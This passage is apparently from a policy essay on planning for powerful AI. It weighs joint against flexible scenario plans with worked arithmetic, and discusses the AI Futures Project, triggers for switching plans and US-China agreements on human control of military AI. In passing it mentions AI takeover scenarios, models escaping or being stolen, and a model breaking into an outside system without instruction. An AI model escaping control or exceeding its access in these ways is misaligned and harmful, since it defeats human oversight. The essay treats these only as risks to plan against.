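The AI Futures Project invites challenges to that picture too. It offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast, and bets to people who disagree. It also published two endings, one where the race continues and one where it slows down. These are better safeguards than British pandemic planners had, but their reach may be limited. The project lists three past scenarios as good enough to earn the prize, and one is titled *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, so an alternative can qualify and still assume the same danger and speed.

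The group has since moved from forecasting towards recommending. Before releasing its newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, it had said that its next major scenario would show roughly how the US government should act. A forecast is easy to check if nobody acts on it, but if a government follows a recommended plan and no disaster happens, it will be hard to tell whether the plan worked or there was never any danger.

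### Which departures matter

Events will differ from any detailed scenario. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier one in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a contributor to the later scenario, describes it as remarkably accurate. But he expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI's first win against people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

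A wrong detail harms only the plans that depend on it. Someone preparing for powerful AI in 2022 would have lost little by misjudging the date of a Diplomacy match, but more by hiring hundreds of people to fight AI propaganda. Sir Patrick Vallance's advice to build general capabilities applies here, because a team trained to isolate a misbehaving model is useful whether the model is stolen, escapes or makes a mistake.

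The last step in the worry, that the harm from a wrong plan outweighs the benefit of coordination, has the least evidence behind it. Britain lost valuable time in 2020 because it had no alternative to its strategy, but in the SimCity experiment, teams with poor mental models repaired their cities faster when their members agreed. There is no record of joint plans for AI succeeding or failing, but we can use arithmetic to show what the answer depends on.

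### When joint planning pays

Suppose, using invented figures, that companies and governments can either make one joint plan or each make their own. The joint plan rests on a single framing of what the danger is, how fast it arrives, what its signs are and who must respond. It succeeds 90% of the time if that framing is right, because everyone acts together, but only 20% of the time if it is wrong. Separate plans work less smoothly, but some of them are likely to suit whatever happens. They succeed 60% of the time if the framing is right and 50% if it is wrong.

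If p is the probability that the framing is right, the chances of success are:

joint plan = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

separate plans = 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p

Joint planning does better only if the framing is more than 50% likely to be right, because the joint plan gains 30 points when the framing is right and loses 30 when it is wrong. If a joint plan built on a wrong framing succeeded only 5% of the time, the loss would be 45 points, and the framing would have to be more than 60% likely to be right.

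Planners are likely to overestimate p. When officials in Friedman's survey called a statement 90% likely, it was true 57% of the time. If p is 90%, the joint plan beats separate plans by 24 points, but if p is 57%, it beats them by only about 4. The officials were judging statements about world affairs, not AI, so the error might differ in size.

A detailed framing also has many ways to be wrong. If planners are 80% likely to be right about each of the four parts (the danger, the speed, the signs and the response), and the parts are independent, they have only a 41% chance of being right about all four. The parts are linked in practice, so the true figure is probably higher, and a plan can still work if one part is wrong. But the calculation shows why Lifland's trade-off matters, since adding detail makes a scenario more useful for finding problems but less likely to be true.

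### A second scenario and a reason to switch

Now suppose the joint planners also prepare for a second scenario and agree beforehand on what would make them switch to it. When the first framing is right, their success rate falls from 90% to 85% because they split their effort and occasionally switch by mistake. When it is wrong, they notice and switch in time in half of cases. They then succeed 70% of the time, because the second scenario doesn't always fit either. In the other half, they succeed 20% of the time, as before, so their average success rate with a wrong first framing is 45%.

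| Chance that the first framing is right | One joint plan | Separate plans | Joint plan with a second scenario and agreed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 51% | 49% |
| 30% | 41% | 53% | 57% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| 70% | 69% | 57% | 73% |
| 90% | 83% | 59% | 81% |

The flexible plan does best when the first framing is between about 17% and 83% likely to be right. Nobody knows the true probability, but that range covers most of what a reasonable person could believe about AI, which is the main reason to prefer the flexible plan.

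This depends on the planners switching. If they never do, the second scenario only adds work. The flexible plan is then worse than the simple joint plan, and it beats separate plans only when the first framing is more than about 55% likely to be right. If that probability is 50%, the switch has to work at least one time in ten to make the second scenario worthwhile.

Good triggers therefore matter more than a large collection of scenarios. Planners should choose events that are hard to reinterpret, and write them down before anyone has a reason to explain them away. One trigger might be a model breaking into an outside system without being instructed to. Another might be the leading company being less than two months ahead of the next, which would rule out any plan that relies on the leader pausing alone. A third might be research speeding up by less than half the expected amount for a year,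 which would suggest that the planners had more time than they thought and could reconsider.

Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on a trigger. British ministers asked for planning on other kinds of pandemic, and the next committee left it off its list. The AI Futures Project intends to revise its timelines regularly, but its update for the second quarter of 2026 came late, partly because the team was busy publishing its next scenario. The delay did no harm because the timelines had hardly changed, but it shows that new work can hold up checks on old work, even in a group that cares about checking.

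### Sharing a procedure without a diagnosis

Planners could avoid much of the problem by agreeing on what to do and leaving open what they expect to happen. A hospital can require a call for help after two failed attempts at an airway without deciding in advance why the attempts failed. The White House accord partly works this way. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a single test method. Six companies with six auditors might therefore find problems that one company with one test would miss. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Shared standards would make their results easier to compare, but if the companies all adopt the same tests, they would all miss any problem those tests don't detect.

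The direct channel between the US and China could carry news of a stolen model, an escaped one or a software fault that looks like an attack, so it commits neither side to one theory of how a crisis would begin. It is useful under so many framings that its p is close to 1.

A procedure can be so loose that the parties only think they agree. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose a minor target alone would break the first limit but might not break the second. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's broader account, in which Xi told Trump about ensuring that AI "remains under human control". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written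 statement after the talks included the military agreement. The two governments may mean different things, like the two control-room operators who both recognise "the usual" problem.

Concrete scenarios would expose a difference like that. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. If officials from both countries separately worked through the same ten invented incidents, and wrote down which ones broke the agreement and which they would report, they would soon see where their understandings differ. They would not need to agree on which incident is the most likely.
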